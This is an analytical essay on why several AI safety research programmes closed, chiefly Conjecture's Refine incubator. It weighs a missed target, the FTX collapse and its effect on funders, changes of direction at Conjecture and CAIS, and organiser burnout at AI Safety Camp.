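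### Whether Refine closed because it missed its target

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Conjecture had made any expansion depend on the first cohort's success. Shimi then judged that the cohort had missed its target, and the first reason he gave for stopping was the effort it would take to do better. If two participants had developed radically new agendas, he and Conjecture would have found it much harder to drop the programme.

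However, he thought he knew what had gone wrong and had specific ideas for improving the programme. Missing the target was a reason to make those changes, and he closed the programme only because he no longer thought fixing it was worth the effort. If the target was wrong, even a second cohort that met it would have been a poor use of his time.

Shimi's doubts about the target may be connected to the disappointing score. He defended the target in July and questioned it in November, with the pilot in between. Watching five capable people miss a target is a good reason to ask whether it was the right one, but it would also tempt most people to decide that the target hadn't mattered so much. We can't tell from the retrospective how much each of these contributed to his doubts, and when somebody asked him about Refine some months later, he didn't think there was much to add.

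Refine probably would not have closed when it did if it had met its target, but missing the target was not enough on its own to close it. The organisers of PIBBSS were also dissatisfied with their first cohort's output but still thought the fellowship was worth the effort, whereas by November 2022 Shimi no longer thought Refine was.

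## The loss of FTX money

For less than nine months in 2022, the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were among the largest donors to AI safety. Their charity, the FTX Foundation, opened its Future Fund in late February to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million.

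Some of the money went to conceptual research. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for work on alignment theory, and a $200,000 grant was meant to pay a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy on agent foundations. The fund also gave AI Safety Camp $290,000. A second cohort of Refine would have been similar to these projects.

The Future Fund was also unusually fast. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors chose projects, and the fund's staff checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually approving a grant within 72 hours. Regrantors had made 168 grants by mid-June. The staff made another 25, which were much larger on average, and the fund accepted 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call.

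The whole FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably not honour many it had already promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. It had misused its customers' money, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for the fraud (Fortune, 2024).

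### How the collapse reached other programmes

The collapse most directly hurt the Future Fund's own grantees. Some never received the money they were counting on. Others had received it but were afraid to spend it, because a bankruptcy estate can demand the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy (a clawback). Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the LTFF and several other projects, returned everything it had received from FTX and its foundation, about $26.8 million.

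Smaller grantees had reason to worry too. *FTX examiner report*, a forum post about the official investigation, says the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, and mentions many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had until November 2024 to sue. A cautious organisation would therefore have left the money unspent for two years, and a fellowship that runs every summer could have missed two rounds.

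Programmes that FTX had never funded could still suffer, because FTX's former grantees now turned to the remaining funders. Open Philanthropy responded in November by pausing most new commitments in AI safety and other areas concerned with the long-run future. The pause lasted until about the end of the year. In *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2023) explained how the organisation then set a new funding bar.

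Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would choose if they could make only one. They then sorted the grants into tiers and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own spending in these areas would have easily met the new bar, and about 70% would have met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate.

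The 45% that would have gone unfunded is a share of money, not of grantees. Staff sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant well above the second, so a project could keep part of its funding. Besides the loss of FTX money, the bar rose because the wealth of Open Philanthropy's main donors had fallen with Meta's share price and the number of people seeking grants had been growing for years. Karnofsky expected total spending to stay level or rise.

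The LTFF raised its bar for grants at about the same time. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming its managers had scored applications consistently. They attributed the change to the fall in money available for such projects. But applications also rose, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

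The LTFF did not cut its spending. It paid out about $12.2 million in the 16 months to April 2023, or roughly $760,000 a month, and by that spring it was spending about $1 million a month. But more applicants were competing for the money, and some of them would presumably have applied to the Future Fund if it had survived.

By July 2023 the LTFF had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. It held back roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that had passed its bar until it could raise more. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, but was replacing its direct support with a temporary offer to match small donors' gifts, because both sides wanted the LTFF to be more independent. A second Refine cohort in August 2023, a year after the first, would have needed its money around then.

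The loss of money that people had only expected is much harder to document. By June 2022 regrantors had used about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them, and the Future Fund's staff thought the scheme should probably continue in some form after its trial ended that autumn. An organiser planning a new programme that summer could reasonably have hoped for a quick answer from one of 100 regrantors. Six months later, they would have had to persuade one of a handful of funders with higher standards and longer queues. Some organisers in that position wouldn't have applied at all, leaving no lost grant or refusal in the records.

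### Refine's money

No public record shows FTX money going directly to Refine. The LTFF paid for the cohort, and court papers on Effective Ventures' settlement appear to assign about $750,000 of the original FTX donations to the LTFF. Refine's grant could have included a small part of that money. The five participants had finished before the exchange failed, so the collapse came too late to interrupt the programme.

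| Date | Funders | Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Late February 2022 | Future Fund opens | |
| April 2022 | | Shimi invites applications |
| August to October 2022 | | Cohort runs |
| 10 November 2022 | Future Fund team resigns | |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | |
| 24 November 2022 | Open Philanthropy's pause still in force | Shimi announces that he plans no new cohort |
| End of 2022 | Open Philanthropy's pause ends and the LTFF raises its bar | |

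Shimi published his retrospective 13 days after the bankruptcy, according to the date Ruby and Bagiński list for it, so the collapse may have influenced him. But he didn't say when he had decided, and it could have been in October, when the cohort finished and FTX still looked healthy. The LTFF probably raised its bar too late to affect him directly, though he could have guessed that money was about to become scarce.

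He didn't mention money or FTX in the retrospective. He came closest in the last of his three reasons for stopping, where he called his work at Conjecture more neglected than field-building "at least in the current climate".

Shimi's replies to comments suggest that the "climate" could have been a field with many more training programmes in it, although the date also fits a reference to FTX. He wrote that Refine now felt less useful, partly because most of the other programmes hadn't existed or weren't well established when he came up with the idea. He had been frustrated that people outside America had nothing to join in person and that no programme spent much time on conceptual alignment. MATS, PIBBSS and others were now filling those gaps.

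Shimi wrote that his pilot had failed and did not mention money. This was in late November 2022, when people across the field were discussing FTX and a founder who had run out of money could have said so without embarrassment. If funding had been the main obstacle, it's strange that he gave only the less flattering explanation.

Shimi may also have avoided the subject of FTX because Bankman-Fried had invested in his employer and people connected to FTX had to be careful about what they wrote in public. Two years later, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* still asked readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. But Shimi could have written, without naming FTX, that he had no funding for another cohort.

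### Tracing the grant

The LTFF's public list has no entry for Refine, but one grant on it may well have funded the programme. Bergal and colleagues list a March 2022 award of $234,121 to Jessica Cooper to try out a new London organisation meant to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. Shimi wrote that Refine came mostly from his frustration with the slow growth of conceptual research and from a project for an independent lab with Cooper. He announced a programme in London a month after the award.

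The match is far from certain. The description doesn't mention Shimi, conceptual research or an incubator, and Refine was part of an existing company, not a new organisation. The sum is also rather large, at about $47,000 for each of the five participants, whose stipends for three months came to only $9,000 each. Housing and travel are very unlikely to have cost the other $38,000. If this was Refine's grant, it probably also paid for staff or some other part of Cooper's project.

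Other entries in the list fit less well. An anonymous grant for AI safety field-building in February 2022 was for $32,568, less than the $45,000 needed for the stipends alone. Refine's grant could instead be one of the 52 that recipients asked the fund not to report. Those averaged about $27,000, so Refine's would have been one of the larger ones. It is therefore plausible that Cooper's award paid for Refine, but no funder or organiser has publicly confirmed it.

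If Shimi had wanted to run Refine again, he could have applied to the LTFF, which already knew and liked his work. He had been doing independent alignment research on an LTFF grant when the fund gave him another $17,355 in late 2021 because he was short of money. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the fund remained excited by his research.

### Whether a second cohort could have found money

If the first cohort cost about $234,000, a second would have been a large request by the LTFF's standards. None of the fund's public grants from December 2022 to March 2023 exceeded $195,000, though several earlier in 2022 had. The fund also slowed down briefly after the collapse. It lists 19 awards dated November 2022, three dated December and 13 dated January, though the holidays may explain part of the dip.

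The LTFF continued to fund Conjecture, however. In February 2023 it awarded $72,827 for a two-day workshop that brought Western alignment researchers together with AI researchers and entrepreneurs in Japan. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the application, trusted Conjecture to organise the event well. But Parikh had some concerns about the company and worried that the grant would free it to spend its own money on less valuable projects. Partly for that reason, Parikh treated the grant as only about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been.

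A second application for Refine could have met the same objection. Conjecture had investors and discretion over how it spent their money, so a funder might have asked why it needed a grant for five stipends. That would have made a grant harder to get, but the investors' money also made Refine less dependent on grants than a stand-alone charity would have been. If Conjecture had badly wanted another cohort, it could have paid for at least a cheap one.

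FTX's collapse may have hurt the finances of Conjecture itself. Conjecture named Bankman-Fried among its investors at its launch, but it isn't clear how much he invested or how his downfall affected the company's plans. A company that has sold shares can normally keep the money if the buyer goes bankrupt, but Conjecture could no longer hope for more from him and may have found it harder to attract other investors. But the company had grown from four people in late 2021 to at least 22 by the middle of 2023, so it can't have been in a desperate state.

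Two other training programmes, MATS and PIBBSS, received new grants within five months of the bankruptcy. Both had better results than Refine, at least by their own organisers' standards. An incubator that had just declared its pilot a failure might have been among the 28% of projects that the LTFF would no longer fund, but there is no sign that Shimi asked for funding.

### AI Safety Camp and the Alignment Research Center

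The collapse of FTX seriously damaged AI Safety Camp. The Future Fund's $290,000 was meant to cover part of two directors' salaries and the costs of a physical camp. After the bankruptcy, the organisers froze $255,000 in case the estate demanded it back. In early 2023 they sent Open Philanthropy a short application for replacement funding, which it refused. It also refused at least one other field-building organisation.

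The LTFF gave $72,500 for participants' stipends in December 2022, but the camp also needed money for salaries. By the end of 2023 it had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of it reserved for stipends. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) wrote that they were running the ninth edition without funds and wouldn't run a tenth unless they found some. One donor had promised €5,000, and others had offered $7,000 on a crowdfunding site, which the organisers could keep only if they raised another $21,000 there.

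The tenth edition went ahead because the organisers were willing to work unpaid and the programme could be run very cheaply. A normal online edition would have cost $313,000, but the organisers also planned a $58,000 version, with two people working for four months, no stipends and no help for teams once their projects had started. Participants joined remotely alongside a job or degree, so many could manage without stipends. Refine couldn't have cut its costs in the same way. Its participants worked full time and lived away from home, and most of them probably couldn't have come without stipends and housing.

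The camp had other funding problems besides the loss of FTX money. Remmelt Ellen, one of its organisers, thought that the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's grant programmes and that his public criticism of the funder hadn't helped. An evaluator for two other funds had told Ellen that most of the camp's projects didn't interest him much. The camp could have managed for longer despite these doubts if the Future Fund had survived, but after it closed, the camp had to persuade grantmakers who had never been very enthusiastic.

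The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical alignment nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, lost almost five times as much but recovered with little difficulty. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation and decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set aside the full sum and had returned it by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. It called the decision unusually easy because it hadn't spent most of the grant and had other supporters "happy to fill our funding gap".

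MATS was also well protected. Open Philanthropy paid for it through two sponsors. One of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), returned all its FTX funds, and MATS kept growing. The size of the loss evidently mattered less than whether another large donor already liked the work. A new incubator with one funder and no successful cohort would have been in a position more like AI Safety Camp's than ARC's, but without the camp's many alumni or its ability to run on $58,000.

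### Trigger or background

The collapse of FTX could have triggered a closure only if the organisers lost FTX money, or learned that they couldn't get it, before they decided to stop. None of the three documented cases clearly meets that condition. The AI Safety Research Program held its last retreat in early 2020, about two years before the FTX Future Fund opened. The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship took place entirely after the bankruptcy, with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. The collapse could still have made a second fellowship harder to fund, but there is no public evidence that CAIS tried to fund one.

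Refine is the only incubator for which the dates allow FTX to have been the trigger. The only evidence that it was is that Shimi announced the closure 13 days after the bankruptcy and made an ambiguous remark about the climate. However, he gave three other reasons and admitted that the pilot had failed, and there is no known application. The news may have settled a decision he was already leaning towards, but he had enough other reasons to make the same choice in a good year for funding.

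As a background condition, the collapse is more plausible. The invented example of a programme that needs its money, its organiser and its host every year gives a rough idea of how much a higher bar might matter. In that example, the funder renewed with probability 0.8. If a new bar excludes 28% of the grants that would have passed before, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576, and the chance of another cohort becomes

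0.576 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.32,

down from about 0.45. Out of 100 such programmes, 68 would close after a given year instead of 55. So the higher bar would account for 13 of the 68 closures, or about one in five.

FTX probably accounts for a smaller share than that, because falling stock prices and a growing number of applicants also raised the bar. But for a small residential programme with disappointing results, the risk from a higher bar could be well above the 28% average. The calculation also leaves out organisers who gave up before applying.

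The collapse may have had more effect on whether anyone else restarted Refine. In 2022, a person who liked the idea could have asked a regrantor for money and perhaps received it within a week. By the summer of 2023, that person would have been competing with projects that had already met the LTFF's standard for funding and were still waiting for the money.

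## Changes of direction at host organisations

Refine and the CAIS Philosophy Fellowship both belonged to larger organisations that also did other work. Such a host may provide a programme's staff, offices or legal entity. In a host pivot, the host changes its priorities and the programme no longer fits them, even if there is still money for it and the organiser wants to continue.

When the organiser works for the host, the host's change of direction is hard to distinguish from the organiser's change of mind. One way to separate them is to imagine that only one had changed. If the host would have refused another cohort even though the organiser still wanted one, the host's change of direction was enough to close the programme. If the host would have kept supporting the programme, under the same organiser or a colleague, the organiser's change of mind mattered more. Sometimes either change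 alone would have been enough.

The risk also depends on what the host provides. A programme can replace a sponsor that only handles its money and legal affairs. MATS received its early grants through two outside sponsors and later ones through its own organisation. Refine was much harder to separate from its host, which employed the programme's only mentor.

### Conjecture's original plan

When Conjecture introduced itself in April 2022, it planned to combine conceptual research, applied research on AI models and a home for independent conceptual researchers who brought their own funding. Shimi would manage this home, which would include the incubator. Someone who finished Refine with a promising idea and a grant could therefore have hoped to stay on at Conjecture.

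The company's own research was also broad, so an incubator for unusual ideas fitted in well. The company planned to study language models as simulators, which can produce many different characters without having a fixed goal of their own. It also planned work on interpretability, the attempt to understand the computations inside a neural network, and on the history and philosophy of alignment, including a search for ideas that researchers had abandoned too soon.

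Conjecture was a for-profit company that intended to sell products from the beginning. Its founders argued that this would let them raise money quickly, offer researchers security for years, and keep complete control. Later product work was therefore a change of emphasis within the original plan.

### The new strategy of November 2022

Conjecture announced Refine's closure on 23 November 2022 in *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, which also presented a new strategy for the whole company. Shimi published his own account the next day.

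Conjecture thought that most of its work so far had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its essay on simulators had been popular, but experienced researchers hadn't found it helpful. An interpretability project had proposed polytopes, a kind of geometric region, as a better unit of analysis than single neurons, but nobody could yet do much with the idea. Shimi's epistemology team, which studied how to make progress on alignment, had mostly drawn attention to the hard problem without making progress on it. Refine had turned out to be better at field-building than at research.

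Refine's poor result was quite ordinary for Conjecture. Interpretability and epistemology got similarly harsh reviews, yet the company kept both in its plans, so a disappointing first eight months was evidently not enough to end a project there.

Conjecture still believed that a larger portfolio of research bets would give the best chance of success, but it had limited money, so it decided to concentrate on "a unifying agenda for the time being". This agenda would connect interpretability, language model research, epistemology and building research tools. It had no obvious place for five newcomers developing their own radically different agendas.

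Conjecture had raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors, and was not short of money by the standards of AI safety organisations. But it wanted to grow, and its senior staff had spent much of their time seeking funding from the main alignment funders. In August, while Refine was starting, Conjecture discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund's team and about 15 of the fund's regrantors. It regretted how long the fundraising had taken and the months it had spent making its research easier for funders to follow.

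FTX had gone bankrupt 12 days before the retrospective appeared. Conjecture wrote that alignment funding had been heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", which almost certainly refers to the collapse. The bankruptcy therefore probably worsened a funding problem that already worried the company. The interpretability team said it had learned more in the past two months than in the previous six, which suggests that it had switched to shorter research cycles by late September, before the bankruptcy.

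Conjecture wanted to depend less on alignment funders. It planned to raise more from venture capitalists and wished it had started building products sooner. It was setting up a separate product arm, Lemma Labs, to make many demos and see which ones people liked. Verbalize, a transcription tool, followed in early 2023.

In March the company had doubted that it could do much to bring AI researchers and organisations together on safety, but by November it was working on this directly. At first this mostly meant cooperating with other alignment labs, holding public debates and talking to machine learning researchers who hadn't heard the technical arguments for alignment. Work with politicians became more prominent later.

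### The move to cognitive emulation

Conjecture made its best-known change of direction three months after announcing the end of Refine. *Cognitive Emulation*, published on 25 February 2023, introduced the company's new main safety proposal, which was to build AI that reasons in ways people can follow. The company described such systems as "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

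Most developers train a large neural network on a huge amount of data and find out afterwards what it can do. Conjecture proposed that developers instead combine simpler parts that carry out recognisable steps of human thinking. Each part could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it did its job without hidden side effects. Developers would keep track of the parts they didn't understand and use as few of them as possible.

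If Conjecture's approach worked, the company could predict the limits of the whole system and keep its abilities at roughly the human level. The system would tend to fail in familiar, human ways. Conjecture did not present this as a full solution to alignment. A careful user could use such a system safely, but a careless or malicious one could still do great harm with it.

Conjecture took a long time to make cognitive emulation its whole strategy. According to *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024), the company's first rough ideas for it dated from late summer 2022 and became clearer around the turn of the year, but it needed another year of work before it was sure. By February 2024 it was "all in", had its first business customers and was selling reliability as much as safety. Leahy, its chief executive, gave the example of a system that could do ten simple tasks in order every time without getting distracted,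 even if it wrote worse poetry than GPT-4.

At the end of 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) described the work as a kind of software engineering. Leahy and Alfour wanted to turn instructions a manager might write for an intern into programs engineers could test and maintain. Leahy ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with extinction risk from AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

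### Whether the pivot ended Refine

| Date | Conjecture's strategy | Refine |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Broad research portfolio, with products planned | Part of the launch plan |
| Late summer 2022 | First ideas for cognitive emulation | Cohort under way |
| 23 November 2022 | One unifying agenda, a product arm and work on coordination | Company announces that it won't run a new cohort |
| 24 November 2022 | | Shimi publishes his reasons |
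| 25 February 2023 | Cognitive emulation announced as the main safety proposal | |
| Early 2024 | Full commitment to cognitive emulation | |

Conjecture's decision to narrow its research portfolio is a more likely cause of Refine's closure than cognitive emulation, because the company announced the narrowing and the end of Refine at the same time. It isn't clear which decision came first. Cognitive emulation probably came too late to be a cause. A few people at Conjecture may have been discussing it while the cohort was running, but the company's ideas were still rough.

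The new strategy made Refine a worse fit. A company with a wide portfolio could hope that a participant would find its next research direction. Once it had chosen a single agenda, another cohort would mostly have produced ideas it didn't plan to pursue. Conjecture also seems to have let its April plan to host independent researchers lapse, since it didn't mention the plan when reviewing its first eight months. If so, Refine's participants would have had one fewer place to go next.

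However, Conjecture still supported training. It was the legal and financial sponsor of a MATS cohort in London and of ARENA, a programme that teaches engineering skills for alignment research, and called this a "bright spot". Sponsorship mainly took up its operations staff's time, not its researchers'. The company was also recruiting for at least nine jobs, so it had some room to grow. It named openings for research engineers, a security lead, a machine learning engineering lead and some non-technical staff.

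Shimi gave three reasons for stopping, and none was a change of strategy at Conjecture. The new agenda included his epistemology team, so he was moving to another of the company's projects, one that he and Conjecture both wanted. In Conjecture's account of Refine, he describes this work as promising "to me and Conjecture".

The two retrospectives also contain much the same argument. The company wrote that field-building was "instrumental to alignment but not direct progress", and a day later Shimi wrote that he had become suspicious of goals as instrumental as Refine's. He may have persuaded his colleagues, they him, or they may have reached the view together. The last is at least as likely as the others, since the company had started the year with eight people.

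It is unclear whether Conjecture would have run a second cohort if Shimi had wanted to continue. It might well have agreed, because the LTFF had paid for the first cohort and, with a new grant, a second would have required mainly Shimi's time. But Conjecture had just decided to focus on direct progress, so it had little reason to give Refine to somebody else when Shimi lost interest. The pivot therefore helps explain why Conjecture let the programme go, though Shimi's decision can be explained without it.

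Refine would probably have faced more trouble in 2023 even if he had stayed keen. The two researchers who wrote the simulators essay left Conjecture in late 2022, and many of its interpretability researchers left after the move to cognitive emulation. Conjecture also kept most technical details of the new agenda private. By August 2023, a second cohort would have had fewer researchers to talk to and couldn't easily have discussed the company's main work with them.

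### The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship

CAIS both hosted and organised its Philosophy Fellowship, so the programme had no outside organiser who could have taken it elsewhere. It could end simply because the people running CAIS preferred to do something else.

The Center for AI Safety wanted the fellows to publish their clarifications of the field's ideas, so that researchers and policymakers could set better priorities. It lists 13 guest speakers, including the philosophers Peter Railton, Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan, and four AI researchers, two of them from DeepMind.

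Several of the papers tested assumptions behind common arguments about AI risk. J. Dmitri Gallow wrote about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as power. William D'Alessandro asked whether an AI that followed moral rules would be safe. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that AI agents built around language models would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. Jacqueline Harding's work on what it means for a language model to represent something appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

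The dozen fellows had produced 21 papers by the end of 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). They had also written opinion articles and started two books, three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, and a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Kirk-Giannini edited the issue with Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. It received more than 30 papers, so the fellowship had attracted interest from well beyond its own members.

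This was a lot of work for seven months. The fellows' grants alone came to roughly $34,000 per paper. The number of papers doesn't measure their quality, and some may have been joint work with CAIS staff. For example, CAIS listed a survey of AI deception both in the fellowship's news and among its own research for the year. Still, a reader of CAIS's annual review would have concluded that the fellowship had gone very well.

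The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had hoped to repeat the fellowship if the first round went well. In its annual review at the end of 2023, CAIS praised the results and wrote that they were greatly speeding up the growth of AI safety as an interdisciplinary field, but it did not announce a second round. The review also asked for donations, so staff may have had doubts that they left out. Judging by what CAIS published, though, the fellowship had met its main condition for a repeat.

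It had also found a major funder, Open Philanthropy, after FTX's collapse. Good Ventures dates the $1,433,000 grant to February 2023, when the new funding bar already applied.

Open Philanthropy may have agreed to help before FTX failed, even though the grant is dated later. The fellowship had started in January, and part of the grant was for prizes at a conference held in 2022. CAIS had also promised the fellows their money when it invited applications that year, so it must have had other money or expected a grant. Even so, Open Philanthropy went ahead three months after the bankruptcy, when it was turning down other field-building work. This is evidence that it valued the first cohort, but not that it had promised to pay for a second.

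### CAIS after the fellowship

For 2024, CAIS planned projects to reduce catastrophic biological risks, improve international coordination and do technical research that could support safety standards and regulation. These were quite different from clarifying the field's concepts. Its review of that year's work did not mention the Philosophy Fellowship (Center for AI Safety, 2024).

| CAIS activity | 2023 | 2024 |
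|---|---|---|
| Philosophy Fellowship | About 12 fellows and 21 papers | Not mentioned |
| Online courses | About 100 participants | 240 participants |
| Papers using its free computing cluster | 32 | 77 |
| Workshop for outside specialists | 20 people on law and AI safety | 20 people on the governance of AI chips |
| Policy work | Public statement on extinction risk and advice to governments | New advocacy arm, California bill and meetings in Congress |

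CAIS became much better known during the fellowship. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which political leaders in Britain, the United States and the European Union discussed in public. It then advised the British government on its AI safety summit. In 2024 it launched an advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed. The fund also campaigned for $10 million for the US government's AI Safety Institute. With this kind of access to governments, CAIS had more ways to use its staff than when it planned the fellowship in 2022.

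CAIS's research highlights for 2023 included three conceptual papers alongside its technical work, but all six highlights for 2024 were about benchmarks or technical safeguards. They included WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions that measures whether an AI model has knowledge useful for making weapons, and HarmBench, a standard way to test models' defences against misuse. CAIS also started Humanity's Last Exam, meant to be an exceptionally hard test of AI systems, and planned to publish many more measurements of capabilities and safety in 2025.

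All this is consistent with a change of direction at CAIS, but doesn't establish one. CAIS appears never to have explained why it didn't repeat the fellowship, and it isn't known when CAIS decided not to, or whether it made a clear decision. The newest item in the fellowship's own news list dates from October 2023. A second cohort on the same schedule would have started in January 2024, so CAIS would have had to begin recruiting by around October.

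CAIS also continued to educate people about the conceptual side of AI safety. In December 2024 it published a textbook for readers without a technical background, which draws on philosophy, economics and safety engineering. It used the book for the online course with 240 participants. Its workshops also continued to bring in academics from other fields, including 14 professors for a workshop on AI chips. The three-day law workshop in 2023 had led some of its participants to found a consortium of legal academics interested in AI safety. CAIS thus had cheaper ways to pursue one of the fellowship's aims, although a few days of discussion could not replace seven months of research.

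The CAIS fellowship ran only once, despite a large grant from the field's biggest funder and a long list of publications. This counts against the view that conceptual programmes close mainly because they lose their funding or have no results to show. The reason it ended is unpublished, but a second cohort would also have needed someone at CAIS to choose it over the organisation's other projects.

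Conjecture and CAIS both continued to support newcomers after their programmes ended. Conjecture sponsored courses and fellowships that other people ran, while CAIS taught larger groups online and gave researchers computing power. Neither kept paying a small group to think about conceptual questions for months. Doing so is an expensive way to help a dozen people or fewer, and the host must be willing to wait for results.

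## Organisers: exhaustion, better uses of their time and the lack of a successor

Shimi was Refine's founder, organiser and only mentor, so the programme couldn't outlast his interest in it unless somebody else took over. An organiser may leave because burnout makes them unable or unwilling to continue, or because they judge that other work matters more. Their leaving closes the programme only if nobody else can or will run it.

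These three problems have different remedies. An organiser who burned out might return after a rest or with more help. One who has found more important work won't return for a higher salary, but may be glad to hand over the incubator. An incubator that depends on one person needs a second organiser, preferably before anyone wants to leave.

Shimi's retrospective, published by Conjecture, gives no grounds for thinking he was burned out. He mentions great moments, support within the group and a crash course in management from which he learned a lot. He opens with a line from Marcus Aurelius that advises people who want tranquillity to do less, or rather to do what is essential. A tired organiser might choose that line, but so might one who had just decided which work was essential, and most of the post is about that decision. Still, people don't always admit to exhaustion on their employer's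 website, so the fact that he doesn't mention it is only weak evidence that he wasn't exhausted.

### Shimi's argument for stopping

He made a case about opportunity cost, which comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A Refine that fully aimed at its target would take more effort than the first cohort had.
2. Most other field-builders are better at the job than Shimi.
3. MATS and similar programmes will train new conceptual researchers anyway.
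4. The epistemology team's work is promising, and nobody else is doing it.
5. So Shimi should work on epistemology instead of running another cohort.

The premise about effort is the most likely to be true, because wider advertising, stricter selection and a new curriculum would all have taken organisers' time, even if the programme had stayed the same length.

His low opinion of himself as a field-builder is harder to assess. He thought his only real contribution was his own idiosyncratic ideas, which he could share without running a programme. He could share a reading list that way, but he had also spent ten weeks criticising each participant's ideas, which he couldn't do in a document. He was comparing himself, after a single cohort, with people who mostly ran courses and apprenticeships, so even an accurate comparison wouldn't show that any of them could run a better incubator.

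The epistemology team's work may have been neglected because it was unpromising. By Conjecture's own account, Shimi was leaving a pilot that had missed its target for a team that had little to show after eight months. He may have been right to leave, since eight months is a short time for fundamental research, but the incubator had also had little time to succeed in its three months.

### Whether MATS filled the gap

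The premise about MATS fits badly with what Shimi had written four months earlier, in July, in Conjecture's account of the model behind Refine. He described MATS there as a way of producing researchers for established agendas, which he had set up Refine to avoid.

He gave some reasons for his change of view in the comments under Conjecture's retrospective. He had shared his ideas with the MATS organisers, including a basic reading list on how messy most scientific progress has been, and believed they would use these ideas in a future round. The organisers also seemed to be trying to show participants more of the field than their own mentor's part of it. He expected them to ask for his advice if they ever considered something like Refine.

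The reader Shimi was answering saw large differences between MATS and Refine. MATS gave each participant a mentor, didn't emphasise new agendas and recruited almost entirely among people already close to AI safety. Another reader, who took part in the 2021–22 MATS pilot, remembered it as more open-ended than the later rounds. If that is right, MATS had been moving away from Refine's approach just when Shimi expected it to move closer.

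In the winter of 2023–24, interpretability dominated the programme so heavily that MATS planned to reduce its share and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. According to MATS, only one of the advisors it then used worked on agent foundations, while three worked on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check) and five on governance or security. These figures cover the advisors who rated the mentors, not the mentors themselves, and most advisors worked in several fields, but the figures don't suggest that conceptual research was a priority.

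For a report on the field's hiring needs, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people so that MATS could go on training the kind of researchers that safety teams wanted. In 2024 some readers objected that the most capable newcomers should be looking for new ideas, whatever the teams wanted. A MATS team member replied that the programme hoped to keep supporting novel ideas where its constraints allowed, but that it wasn't Refine. One critic agreed that MATS shouldn't turn into Refine, but pointed out that this was no argument against using a fifth of the programme for something similar.

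MATS staff have also acknowledged a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. One thought the share of participants strongly inclined towards conceptual work had fallen over the years, although the number of such participants had probably risen as the programme grew.

Theory is one of seven tracks in MATS's *Winter 2026*, and MATS's *Summer 2026* still includes agent foundations. MATS says successful applicants to the theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. That is a wider range than Refine attracted, though it doesn't include Shimi's linguists and sociologists.

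However, every stream at MATS follows a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and theory fellows must produce something concrete, such as a paper or a formal result. In one London stream described by MATS, fellows look for ways to replace random sampling, the usual way of making certain estimates, with reasoning about a system's structure. The mentor spends the first few weeks helping them find projects that suit their interests, which can include more abstract questions about this kind of reasoning. Fellows therefore have a lot of freedom for an apprenticeship, but they work within a subject the mentor has already chosen.

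The extension phase is the part of MATS most like an incubator, because fellows develop independent research with continued mentoring. About 80% of applicants get in. But by then fellows have spent the main programme working within a mentor's agenda, which is the influence Shimi had worried about.

Shimi was therefore right to expect that MATS would train conceptual researchers, but it didn't take over the task of helping newcomers form their own agendas. This weakens his argument if the field needs the radically different agendas that Refine sought, because MATS was then no substitute for Refine. But he had come to suspect that seeking them was a mistake. If it was, a good apprenticeship in theoretical research, which MATS offers, may be enough.

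### Exhaustion at AI Safety Camp

The best first-hand evidence of exhaustion comes from AI Safety Camp. In June 2023, the camp froze a year's pay for its three staff to cover a possible clawback of its FTX money, and the operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers. In an appeal for money to pay for a third person, they called themselves "a little worn out" from running operations. The appeal gave them a reason to mention this, but they were also using up their savings. In January 2024, they warned that a programme is hard to restart once its organisers have moved on.

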